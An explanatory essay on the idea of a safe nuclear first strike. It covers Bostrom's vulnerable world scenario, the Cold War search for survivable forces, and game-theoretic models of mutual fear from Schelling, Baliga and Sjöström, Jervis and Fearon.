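# The safe first strike: how a decisive new weapon can push rival powers towards a war none of them wants

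## What a safe first strike is

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's forces before the rival can use them. It is safe if the rival cannot then retaliate with damage that the attacker would find unacceptable. "Safe" here means safe for the attacker, since the victim may lose most of its cities. The idea is used mainly in the theory of nuclear war, where it matters because two states that both prefer peace may each come to fear the other enough to attack if a safe first strike is possible.

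In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "safe first strike" to name an imagined Cold War that differs from the real one in a few technical details. Some technology makes it easy to track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so an explosion destroys any others within a much wider radius. Missile launches are also very hard to detect.

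Each of these details rules out a way of hitting back. An enemy that can find submarines can sink them at the start of a war. If weapons are fragile, a single incoming warhead may destroy several on the ground, so spreading them out helps less. The last resort would be to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors have detected the enemy's and before they land. This is impossible for a country that cannot detect a launch.

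Whichever side struck first in this world would survive relatively unharmed, and the other side would not survive. Bostrom adds in a note that fallout would reach the attacker's allies and to some degree its own territory, and that a worldwide depression would follow. Nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, could make things far worse for the attacker, but war planners of the time largely ignored it. The argument works as long as leaders would have believed they could survive. Bostrom thinks mutual fear could then easily set off a rush to all-out war, an idea he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had modeled it formally.

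### How the superpowers learned to protect their weapons

During the Cold War, both superpowers acquired a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nuclear strategists widely believe that both had a reasonably secure one by the mid-1960s. Neither superpower had one at the start, and both took some time to see that they needed it.

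In a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Michael Gerson traces the problem to two books from 1946. In one, Bernard Brodie treated atomic bombs as a threat to cities and saw little use in a surprise attack, because the attacker would suffer the same in return. In the other, William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases" in which each side would attack the other's atomic forces first and leave the cities for later. Strategists now call this kind of attack, aimed at a rival's weapons and command systems, a counterforce strike. A safe first strike has to be a counterforce strike, because an attack on cities alone leaves the victim's weapons ready to fire.

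Americans remained nervous despite their large lead in atomic weapons. The United States had 428 in 1951 against the Soviet Union's 25, and 1,169 against 120 two years later. NSC-68, an influential American policy paper of the period, warned that two large atomic arsenals might act as "an incitement to war", because Soviet leaders could be tempted to wipe out the American lead with one surprise attack.

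The analyst Albert Wohlstetter, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), explained why the number of weapons in a force is a poor guide to whether it deters. A journalist had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate places, he put the chance of any one of them surviving the attack on it at about one in a million. Deterrence depends on the ability "to strike back in spite of" an attack, and he listed six hurdles that a force must clear to have it. It must operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered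 or evacuated. An attacker who can reliably stop the force at any one of these hurdles has most of what a safe first strike requires.

American planners tried several remedies, all with drawbacks. The most direct was airborne alert, which kept part of the bomber fleet in the air at all times, where an attack on its bases could not catch it. According to Wohlstetter, the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, and often without bombs. Many people in the 1950s believed instead that a third of the American bombers were already aloft and ready. The bombers were built for speed and range, and constant patrols would have been extremely expensive. The United States did adopt airborne alert for a while, but it also increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack.

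The first land-based missiles were poor retaliatory weapons. Fuelling an early Atlas or Titan could take longer than a Soviet missile took to arrive, as Schelling recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson. The United States replaced them with the Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that could launch quickly from a hardened silo, an underground shaft built to withstand a nearby explosion. The silos were far enough apart that an attacker would have to aim at each one separately.

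Bostrom points out that a large silo force could assure one side of a second strike and also threaten the other with a safe first strike. To be sure of retaliating after heavy losses, a country needs a great many missiles. If it fires first, before losing any, it may have enough to destroy the rival's silos. The rival has no way to verify what the owner intends, although it can count the silos.

Submarines came closest to escaping this difficulty. The American Polaris system put nuclear missiles under the sea, where strategists of the time thought they could not be detected. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy explains why submarines are still so hard to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and a submarine can stay submerged for months. Seawater also blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is nearly useless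 and hunters have to rely mostly on sound.

Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a period the United States could identify Soviet submarines individually and "know exactly where they were", in port or at sea. If the admiral was right, one of the three conditions in Bostrom's altered history held in reality for a time against the Soviet side, and the public did not know it.

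Launchers that move by road came last. The Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles on trucks in 1985, a few years before the Cold War ended. These were harder to attack than missiles in silos because an attacker would first have to find them. Wohlstetter had foreseen a political objection to moving missiles by road in Western Europe, where allied governments would have had to accept convoys of nuclear weapons on public roads.

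Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, surprised some American senators by telling them that the United States was building retaliatory forces that could survive an attack, and that he was pleased to see the Soviets do the same. Asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, he answered that the Soviets would consider attacking only if they thought themselves vulnerable. This is the central claim of what strategists call strategic stability, that a rival who is sure it can strike back has less reason to strike first. Schelling recounts the exchange in his foreword to Colby and Gerson.

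Declassified war studies show roughly when American leaders stopped seeing an advantage in going first. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) published summaries from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both countries. Its 1962 report found that the balance after a war would favour the United States whichever side struck first. Millions died on each side in either case, however, so this was still far from a safe first strike. David Coleman's transcript, *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, records President Kennedy giving McNamara's view, as he understood it, in December 1962: the country could not carry out a first strike without taking "an inordinate amount of damage". The subcommittee's 1963 report found that neither country could avoid very severe damage,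 even if the United States struck first, and in September of that year Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a "nuclear stalemate". These were one government's projections and could have been wrong about Soviet forces, but they are better evidence of what the president believed, which is what would have mattered in a crisis.

### Two motives for going first, and the security dilemma

A state with no wish to conquer anyone might still attack first, either pre-emptively, because it believes its rival is about to attack, or preventively, because it expects the rival to be stronger later. American officials attributed both motives to Moscow. In 1950 the CIA estimated that Soviet leaders might deliberately provoke a war when their relative strength peaked, which it expected in about 1952. Such a war would have been preventive. A 1954 study in the National Security Archive collection described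 a scenario in which the Soviets struck pre-emptively in 1957 to forestall an American attack they thought was coming.

Pre-emption relies on warning of an attack, and that warning can be false. The United States kept a pre-emptive option in its nuclear war plan even after Kennedy's "stalemate", for use if it had warning of an impending Soviet attack. Prevention requires only a forecast of future danger, so evidence that the rival is peaceful today does little to remove the motive for a preventive strike.

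Both motives stem from the security dilemma, an older problem that is not specific to nuclear weapons, in which the steps one state takes to be safe make another less safe. Suppose two neighbouring countries each want only to keep the land they have. One of them fears invasion and moves tanks to the border. The tanks could be used to attack as easily as to defend, and its neighbour cannot be certain why they are there, so it brings up tanks of its own. The first country now has more to fear than it did before it moved its tanks.

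The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to a condition much older than modern states, in which groups live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity". No one protects them, so each group gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Herz saw the atomic standoff of his day as only the extreme form of this dilemma.

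At about the same time, the historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). He wrote that people at war see only the enemy's crimes, but historians looking back much later often find that each side was half right and that "a terrible predicament" had set them against each other. He argued that in a bad enough situation, ordinary greed and wilfulness can produce a war that looks as if a villain must have caused it.

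According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen could overcome their mutual suspicion, whereas Herz thought that adversaries could come to recognize each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. Much of the later argument about first strikes is about whether rivals can overcome this suspicion. The answer matters more when a safe first strike is possible, because a state that misjudges a disarming nuclear attack may not have time to correct the mistake, as it usually would if it had misjudged its neighbour's tanks.

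### Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability

Bostrom treats the safe first strike as one example of a wider class, which he calls a "Type-2a" vulnerability. A world has this vulnerability when its technology has advanced enough that powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Devastation here means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that global economic output falls by more than half for more than a decade. The definition also assumes the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the world as it is. States cannot stop every dangerous individual, no reliable mechanism settles disputes between states over vital security interests, and people and governments act from the usual mixture of motives.

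The danger depends heavily on that last assumption. Bostrom contrasts the Type-2a case with a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home. Very few people would want to blow up a city at great risk to themselves, so that world is in danger only because a few among billions would. A Type-2a danger does not require such unusual people. If only one government in a million would ever launch a first strike, it would not be so alarming that a handful of governments could. It becomes alarming when the reason to launch would move almost any government, such as the wish to avoid being destroyed first.

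Fear is the main motive for a nuclear first strike in the real world, but Bostrom notes that there could be others. If new manufacturing or energy technology made physical resources much more valuable, or if population growth made farmland scarce again, a government might expect to profit from a successful attack as well as feel safer after it. Some scholars of international relations believe that conquest has become less profitable as economies have moved beyond heavy industry, and that this has helped to keep the peace. By their reasoning, a technology that made conquest profitable again would be dangerous even if it had no effect on weapons.

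Bostrom suggests that a safe first strike might in future be made possible by advances in biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing (building objects to a design that fixes the place of each atom), vast swarms of killer drones, artificial intelligence, "or something else". He doesn't work out how any of these would disarm a nuclear power, and he regards it as an open question whether such an invention is possible. He also describes a different Type-2a danger from AI, which involves no attack. A leading developer, fearing that a more reckless competitor will release a system first, might release its own before it is safe.

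Writers on war disagree about what would turn the possibility of a safe first strike into an actual attack. Some argue that a technology that rewards whoever moves first puts even contented states under pressure to strike. Others blame hostility, since weapons that terrify an enemy hardly trouble a friend. Others blame the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a promise not to exploit an advantage. Sceptics reply that wars have come from deliberate political choices and very rarely from the fear of a surprise attack. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) is among the most recent works to argue this.

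## How fear of attack can become a reason to attack

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would gladly let him. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder can see this danger, which gives him a reason to shoot first, and the burglar can see that he has this reason. Each further round of this reasoning seems to give both men more reason to shoot, although neither had any at the start.

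Schelling (1960) used this story to introduce the problem of surprise attack in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He saw the same pattern among business partners who might each run off with the joint funds, and in a gang whose members may inform on one another once the police close in. The chapter first appeared as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American research institute RAND. In it he asked whether fear could grow in this way, through a "multiplier" effect, between two people who both reason correctly. If it could, good judgment on both sides would not stop it.

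Schelling first tried to write down the whole chain of suspicion. Let P₁ be the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, P₂ the chance that he thinks the householder really wants to, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he does, and so on. The chance that he shoots is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which rises with every term. If the first three were each 0.1, they alone would bring it to about 0.27. Schelling gave this up because each term is a separate guess. Nobody can work out the fourth from the first three, so the chain is only as long as a person has the stamina to make it.

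### Two rivals who calculate

He replaced the chain with two quantities. The attack probability, P, is the chance that a state attacks even though it has no good reason to. Its leaders might be irrational, they might value victory more than anyone supposed, or someone might launch by mistake. Each state knows its own P and the other's. The strike value, h, is what a successful surprise attack is worth to the attacker, on a scale where undisturbed peace is worth 1.

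In Schelling's example h is 0.5. The victim of a surprise attack gets −0.5, and if both states attack at once each gets 0. Peace is better for both than even a successful attack, and he assumes that two states that can see this will both wait. The table helps show what happens to that decision once each has to allow for the other's P. It gives what each pair of decisions is worth to one state, with P the same for both.

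| What the two states decide | P = 0 | P = 0.2 | P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| This state attacks, its rival waits | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| This state waits, its rival attacks | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If P is 0.2 and both states decide to wait, the chance that neither attacks anyway is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each state is as likely as its rival to be the one that attacks alone, so the gains and losses from that cancel and waiting is worth 0.64. A state that decides to attack has a 0.8 chance of surprising its rival and gaining 0.5, so attacking is worth only 0.4 and both states do better to wait.

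At 0.8 the order reverses. If the rival decides to wait, attacking is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.04. If the rival decides to attack, attacking is worth 0 and waiting is worth −0.1. Both states therefore attack and end with 0, although each would have had 0.04 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both would like to avoid.

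The point at which the decision flips follows from a short calculation. A state that waits gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P. A state that attacks gets h with probability 1 − P and 0 with probability P. Its own risk of attacking by mistake drops out, because a mistaken attack has the same result whatever the leaders had decided. Waiting is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > h − Ph

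which simplifies to P < 1 − h. With h at 0.5, peace holds as long as P is below 0.5. If a new weapon raises h to 0.9, P has to stay below 0.1. Two states that were at peace with P at 0.2 would now attack each other, although neither has become any more aggressive or careless than it was.

This version treats the attacker's gain and the victim's loss as equal. Schelling gives a more general version in a footnote. For peace to hold, the odds of an attack, P/(1 − P), must be lower than the loss from attacking when the other side would not have, divided by the loss from waiting when it would. A safe first strike could make the second loss enormous. Keep h at 0.9, but suppose that the victim loses 9 instead of 0.9. The highest P at which peace can hold then falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how two states might each think an attack very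 unlikely and still consider waiting too dangerous.

Schelling's main result is that fear does not build up gradually among calculating players who know both probabilities, contrary to what the burglar story suggests. If P is below the limit for both states, each knows that the other will wait, so fears about the other's fears add nothing to the chance of war already set by P. If P is above the limit for even one state, both attack. In one of his examples, a steady state with P at 0.2 faces an erratic one with P at 0.8. The steady state attacks in self-defence, and the erratic one foresees this and attacks too. He got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn, with each turn standing for one more round of "he thinks I think".

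The result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides know both numbers. Real governments have to estimate P, and their estimate will be higher for an enemy than for a friend. The result is still useful because it separates a real risk of attack large enough to justify striking first from a self-reinforcing panic. The burglar story combines the two, and Schelling needed a different model for the panic.

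### How a warning system brings the spiral back

People who shoot from nervousness would behave as the story suggests. Each man's fright makes him more likely to fire, which frightens the other, and the danger can grow without limit. But neither man is making a decision. Schelling also considered a government that decides by vote. Its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate, so as an attack looks more likely, more of them vote to strike first. The group can gradually become more dangerous even if each member's tolerance stays the same.

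His main answer was the warning system. Radar operators may see something that could be a bomber or a seagull. They may miss a real attack if they wait for strong evidence, or start a war by mistake if they react to weak evidence. More money can reduce both errors, but on a given budget a state can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose one state comes to think an attack is somewhat more likely. It tells its operators to react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will launch by mistake. Its rival now faces a greater risk of attack, so it loosens its own rules. That increases the danger to the first state, which loosens its rules again. Each state has made a sensible adjustment to a real risk, and neither has decided to attack. The Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described something similar at a press conference that Schelling quotes. He said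 that meteors and electronic interference appear on Soviet radar too, and that if both sides sent up bombers in response, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that the other was really attacking.

Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each state's risk of false alarm rises by half a point for every one-point rise in the other's. If something raises the first state's risk by one point, the adjustments shrink each round, and the risks end up about 1.33 points higher for the first state and 0.67 points higher for the second. If each instead reacted more than one for one, the adjustments would grow each round. Schelling's condition for a stable outcome is that the product of the two rates of reaction is less than 1.

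Warning systems also help in this model, because an attack that the victim detects in time is no longer a surprise. With h at 0.9, a system that catches half of all attacks cuts the effective strike value to 0.45 and raises the highest tolerable P from 0.1 to 0.55. But every false alarm adds to P. Schelling found that each state, acting alone, will tolerate more false alarms than is good for the pair, because part of the danger falls on its rival. If both states were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to agree on identical systems, they would do best to have none. This holds only if a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. If h is above 1, they need some warning to keep attack from being the better choice.

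He doubted that such a bargain could work. Much of the danger lies in the instructions that tell operators how to read the evidence and how long to wait, and outsiders cannot see these instructions. A breach might be discovered only when it led to war, when it would be too late to complain.

Because equipment is easier to observe, he suggests that a state may gain by paying for a better warning system for its rival, or by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

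A case from his footnotes shows how a state can benefit from making itself less dangerous. The steady state has P at 0.2, its erratic rival has P at 0.6, and h is 0.5. The steady state is over its limit, so both attack and get 0. If the steady state can no longer achieve surprise, the best it can get from attacking is 0, while waiting is worth 0.08, so it waits. Its rival knows this and waits too. Both states do better because the steady state has given up an option it would have used only out of fear.

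Schelling thought some improvements in warning would not help, because they would lead a state to accept more false alarms. A third armed power also makes it harder for two rivals to relax, since each must still guard against the third, which might even deliberately provoke a war between them.

### When neither side knows the other's motives

Schelling stopped the spiral in his first model by making P public. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Baliga and Sjöström kept each government's motives private and found that fear could then spread from a few aggressive leaders to everyone. Their survey of this work, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), has the simplest version.

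Two leaders each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. If both are dovish, each gets 0. If only one is hawkish, the dovish leader loses an amount d, which stands for fear, and the hawkish leader gains a smaller amount μ, which stands for greed. A hawkish leader also bears a cost, c, whatever the other does. This cost may be financial, political or moral, and only that leader knows how large it is.

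Let d be 10 and μ be 1, and let c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9. One leader in nine then has a cost below 1 and is a true hawk, who would be aggressive even towards a rival known to be peaceful. A leader with a cost of 1.5 would choose peace if sure that the other would too. But with a one-in-nine chance of meeting a true hawk, the dovish action has an expected loss of about 1.1. The hawkish action costs 1.5 and has an expected gain of about 0.9, for a smaller net loss of about 0.6. This leader therefore turns hawkish, as does everyone else with a cost below 2.

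That makes two leaders in nine dangerous, and the same reasoning moves the line from 2 to 3. With three in nine dangerous, it moves to 4, and so on until it reaches 9 and every leader is hawkish, although eight out of nine would have kept the peace with a peaceful rival. In this version of the model, making true hawks rarer does not prevent this, as long as μ is above zero.

Leaders who would rather suffer aggression than commit it can stop the spread. If costs run from 0 to 12, leaders with costs above 10 will not be hawkish even when they are certain of an attack. They make up one leader in six, and their presence stops the spread at a cost of 4. A third of leaders still choose the hawkish action, four times the number of true hawks.

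Fear spreads here, though it did not in Schelling's first model, because leaders differ from one another and there is always one who is only slightly less inclined to arm than those who already would. The result is sensitive to this range of leaders. Baliga and Sjöström note that an earlier model by Andrew Kydd has only two kinds of state: greedy states, which want war, and security seekers, which want peace. If greedy states are rare enough in that model, security seekers have no reason to arm. In the 2004 paper, the spiral can stop if leaders with low costs of arming are sufficiently uncommon. The theory therefore shows that small doubts can lead to disaster when governments know very little about how close their rivals are to arming, not that they always do.

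The distrust also has to be mutual. If one leader's motives became public, peace would again be very likely as long as true hawks were rare. This is encouraging for efforts to reduce the danger by changing what a few governments believe about each other.

Talking can also help, even though every leader wants the other to be dovish and so has a reason to profess peace. Baliga and Sjöström found a pattern of messages that works despite this. Peaceable leaders and the very toughest, the true hawks, both send a mild message. Leaders in between, who are fairly tough but would hold back if their rival did, care most about knowing what the other will do, and they send a tough message. Two tough messages show that neither leader is a true hawk, so both hold back. If one message is tough and the other mild, both leaders arm. After two mild messages, peaceable leaders hold back and accept a small risk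 that the other is a hawk. Because the middle group has identified itself, fear of the hawks no longer spreads through it to the peaceable leaders. If true hawks are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

Talk has two limits as a remedy that matter for a safe first strike. It doesn't prevent false alarms from an imperfect warning system, because these don't come from misjudging the other side's motives. It also doesn't help if leaders see a large advantage in striking first. Many would then prefer to attack even a rival they knew to be peaceful, so the rival could put little trust in their promises.

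Talk can also make things worse. In a related model, a hawkish extremist who knows the leader of one country sends a public message before the two leaders act. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to set off the second Palestinian uprising. The message alarms the other country and pushes a leader who would have stayed peaceful into aggression. Neither leader can safely ignore it, because each expects the other to respond. Silence doesn't reassure the other country either, since the extremist may be quiet only because the leader is already a hawk.

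### Mistrust and failed deterrence

In the models so far, a threat makes the other side more aggressive, but in other conflicts it makes the other side back down. Game theorists illustrate the first kind of conflict with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep to the plan. They illustrate the second with chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the lecture *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, Baliga (2023) quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who described the First World War as a spiral of hostility that nobody wanted and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler.

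Whether states act aggressively out of fear depends partly on their weapons. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) model two states that can each seize part of a disputed territory and dare the other to resist. If war would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, fear of the other side drives aggression. If war would be very destructive, states are aggressive because they lack fear, as each expects the other to give way. They think the Cold War mostly fit the second case. They cite Nikita Khrushchev's support for the Cuban revolution, which he gave believing that the United States would not risk a major war. In a 2017 version of the paper, they also write that nuclear weapons give the first mover little advantage when there is a second-strike capability.

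A safe first strike would remove that condition. The main model does not cover this case, because a state in it can always avoid war by giving up territory. But Baliga and Sjöström say in a footnote that if states feared a surprise attack that led automatically to war, high costs and a large first-mover advantage could together produce a conflict driven by mistrust. They do not work this out, but it agrees with Schelling's matrix. A technology that threatened second-strike forces might then change the kind of conflict between two nuclear powers, as well as how dangerous it is.

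The difference matters because a policy that suits one kind of conflict can be useless or harmful in the other. Baliga and Sjöström found in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) that hawkish extremists can set off a conflict driven by fear but cannot do so where deterrence is at work. Openness about weapons can also backfire. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, a small country faces a major power that may be either fearful or greedy. A fearful power attacks if it learns that the country has weapons of mass destruction, while a greedy one attacks if it learns that the country has none. The small country can therefore be safest when the major power is unsure whether it has them. Compulsory inspection would remove that doubt and could cause an attack.

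### Forces that survive

Schelling's next chapter, on weapons, begins with another armed pair, two gunfighters in the Old West. The revolver was called the equalizer because either man could use it to kill the other. But it did not ensure that both would die, so whoever drew first had the advantage, and each had reason to fear that the other would draw. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first or have much reason to expect the other to do so.

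Schelling argued that a balance of terror is stable only when both sides have a second-strike capability, which equal numbers do not guarantee. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Two states with 2,000 exposed bombers each would be equal in number, but each would have a strong reason to strike first. In his matrix, forces that can survive an attack lower h. They also reduce each state's need to react quickly to a warning that may be false.

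*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how the chance that a rival's forces survive affects a state's decision to attack for gain. In the model, a first strike is worth trying only if the prize is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the rival's forces, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost. If D is 100 and I is zero, the prize must be above 900 when the strike has a one-in-ten chance of success, but only above about 11 when the chance is nine in ten. The paper is mainly about a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. It argues that the threat of retaliation does not restrain this race, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field and leave it unable to strike back. That conclusion depends on an assumption about what such a system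 could do.

Schelling's arithmetic led him to doubt that fewer weapons are always safer. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To bring the country below 100, an attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the country has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. When both sides have large forces, a rival would have to build many extra missiles to gain the advantage, and would find them hard to hide.

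Schelling's example is compatible with Bostrom's point that a large silo force can threaten a rival with a safe first strike, because Schelling assumes roughly equal forces and missiles that can each destroy at most one target. Under those assumptions, an attacker with 800 missiles would leave about 400 of its rival's 800 intact. A country with a much larger force, or with several accurate warheads on each missile, could destroy a far larger share. Schelling called the example too specialized to be a strong argument for arms races.

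He concluded more firmly that some types of weapon give their owners more reason to strike first than others. One extreme is a weapon so exposed that its owner must use it first or lose it, or one that is useful only for destroying the enemy's forces before they launch. The other extreme is a well-hidden missile too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. This second kind is horrifying, but its owner gains nothing by firing early. Most weapons fall between these extremes, so a treaty could not simply ban one kind and permit the other.

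Missile submarines were the closest thing to the second kind, and Schelling thought it reassuring for both sides to have them. Like McNamara, he wanted the rival to feel safe, and he suggested that Americans should perhaps not even want to be the only ones with invulnerable submarines. The US Navy still had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets found a method it did not know about, and Schelling advised searching as hard as possible while hoping that no such method existed.

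## The case that offensive technology drives the danger

Schelling's comparison of exposed bombers with hidden submarines suggests that two states' weapons can make them dangerous to each other even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis built a general theory around this idea in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he asked why states survive as well as they do under that dilemma.

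Part of Jervis's answer is that a state is much harder to destroy than a person. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what a rival does instead of responding to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear before acting. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of other states. No authority stood above either country, but only Austria had to threaten others to protect itself. If a safe first strike became possible, every nuclear power would be at least as exposed as Austria was.

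### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis thought that one of the two main influences on the severity of the security dilemma is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when destroying a rival's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. In an arms race, if a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's reply will be smaller again, and the race dies out. In a crisis, if an army does better by attacking than by waiting, each side has a reason to strike as soon as war looks likely.

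The other is whether anyone can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. It also gets warning of what a neighbour may be planning when that neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons.

Together these produce four possible worlds. The table gives Jervis's nuclear example of each.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
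|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: both sides rely on exposed missiles aimed at each other's missiles | Some fear remains, but both can be fairly safe: both rely on well-protected land missiles with one warhead each |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed: both rely on submarines, and both can hunt them effectively | Doubly stable: both rely on submarines that neither can find |

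In the doubly dangerous world, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and may have to attack to keep what they have. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came closest to it, because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had a great advantage over defence. The exposed bombers of the 1950s might have created similar pressure, and he suggested the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their forces were.

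For most of history, defence has been stronger than attack, but offensive and defensive forces have looked alike. Fortresses usually made attack difficult, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also invade. Governments could therefore learn little about a rival's intentions from the kinds of weapons it bought, though they could learn something from how many.

Submarines separate the two kinds of force because their missiles are a poor means of destroying other submarines. Each side can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's. Finding submarines takes different equipment, so a peaceful state could show its intentions by not building that equipment. Jervis doubted that states would hold back if hunting submarines became easy. A government that knows it would never attack tends to assume that its rival knows this too, and it would like more protection than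 the rival's fear of retaliation provides. The United States also had an innocent reason to hunt Soviet submarines, because some could have cut its sea routes to Europe in a long war.

Jervis believed the doubly stable world could have existed in Europe in the early 1900s if leaders had realized what trenches and machine guns would do to an attacking army. Germany and France could both have made their borders nearly impregnable, and neither would have had a reason to hurry in a crisis.

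States can sometimes agree to make attack harder. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This made it hard for either to attack the other's home waters. Jervis counts the agreement as at least a temporary success. By 1930 the ratio was in dispute, and a Japanese spokesman complained that having 60 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers would leave his country open to attack, whereas 70 percent would not.

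Nuclear weapons reverse the ordinary meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". When both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning that each could retaliate after a nuclear attack, Jervis treats this as equivalent to a strong advantage for defence. A shield over a country's cities then counts as offensive, because it might let that country attack without suffering retaliation. Thicker concrete around its missile silos is still defensive, since it helps only if the country is attacked first.

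### When no peaceful bargain can hold

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) derived a condition for how large the advantage of attack must be before peace becomes impossible, which Jervis had not calculated. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a fair fight. No sheriff can hold them to a truce. The prospect of meeting again might deter smaller betrayals, because the victim could retaliate later, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot.

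Suppose that states A and B are dividing something worth 1, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. A gets a share x in peacetime. A's chance of winning is p₁ if it strikes first and p₂ if B does. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A will keep the peace if x is greater than p₁ − a, and B will keep it if x is less than p₂ + b. No value of x satisfies both when

p₁ − p₂ > a + b

No peaceful bargain can hold when striking first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war.

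Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they go to war, whoever attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it, the other side has a 0.3 chance, and each side loses 0.15 by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 to each side, so neither will accept less. Together they would need 1.10, but they have only 1 to divide. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, attacking first is worth 0.45 to each, and any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 can keep the peace.

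Even in the first case, both sides would gain from a truce that someone could enforce. An even split gives each 0.5, while a simultaneous attack with even odds of winning gives each an expected 0.35. But without enforcement, either could get 0.55 by breaking the truce first. In Schelling's model, this corresponds to a strike value above 1, where peace fails even if neither side fears a mad or mistaken attack.

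A safe first strike would change both sides of Fearon's inequality by widening the gap between the two chances of winning and lowering the attacker's cost, since retaliation is the largest part of that cost for a nuclear power. With chances of 0.95 and 0.05, the two sides' costs would have to total more than nine-tenths of the value in dispute for any bargain to hold. Fallout or a nuclear winter might still raise the costs that high, if leaders took them into account.

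Some kinds of offensive advantage do not have this effect. If attacking is merely cheaper than defending, fewer bargains are workable, but Fearon finds no commitment problem, so the states can still trust each other to keep one. If new weapons make stalemate less likely and total victory or total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may become more cautious. Some weapons that Jervis's theory would class as dangerous could therefore make war less likely.

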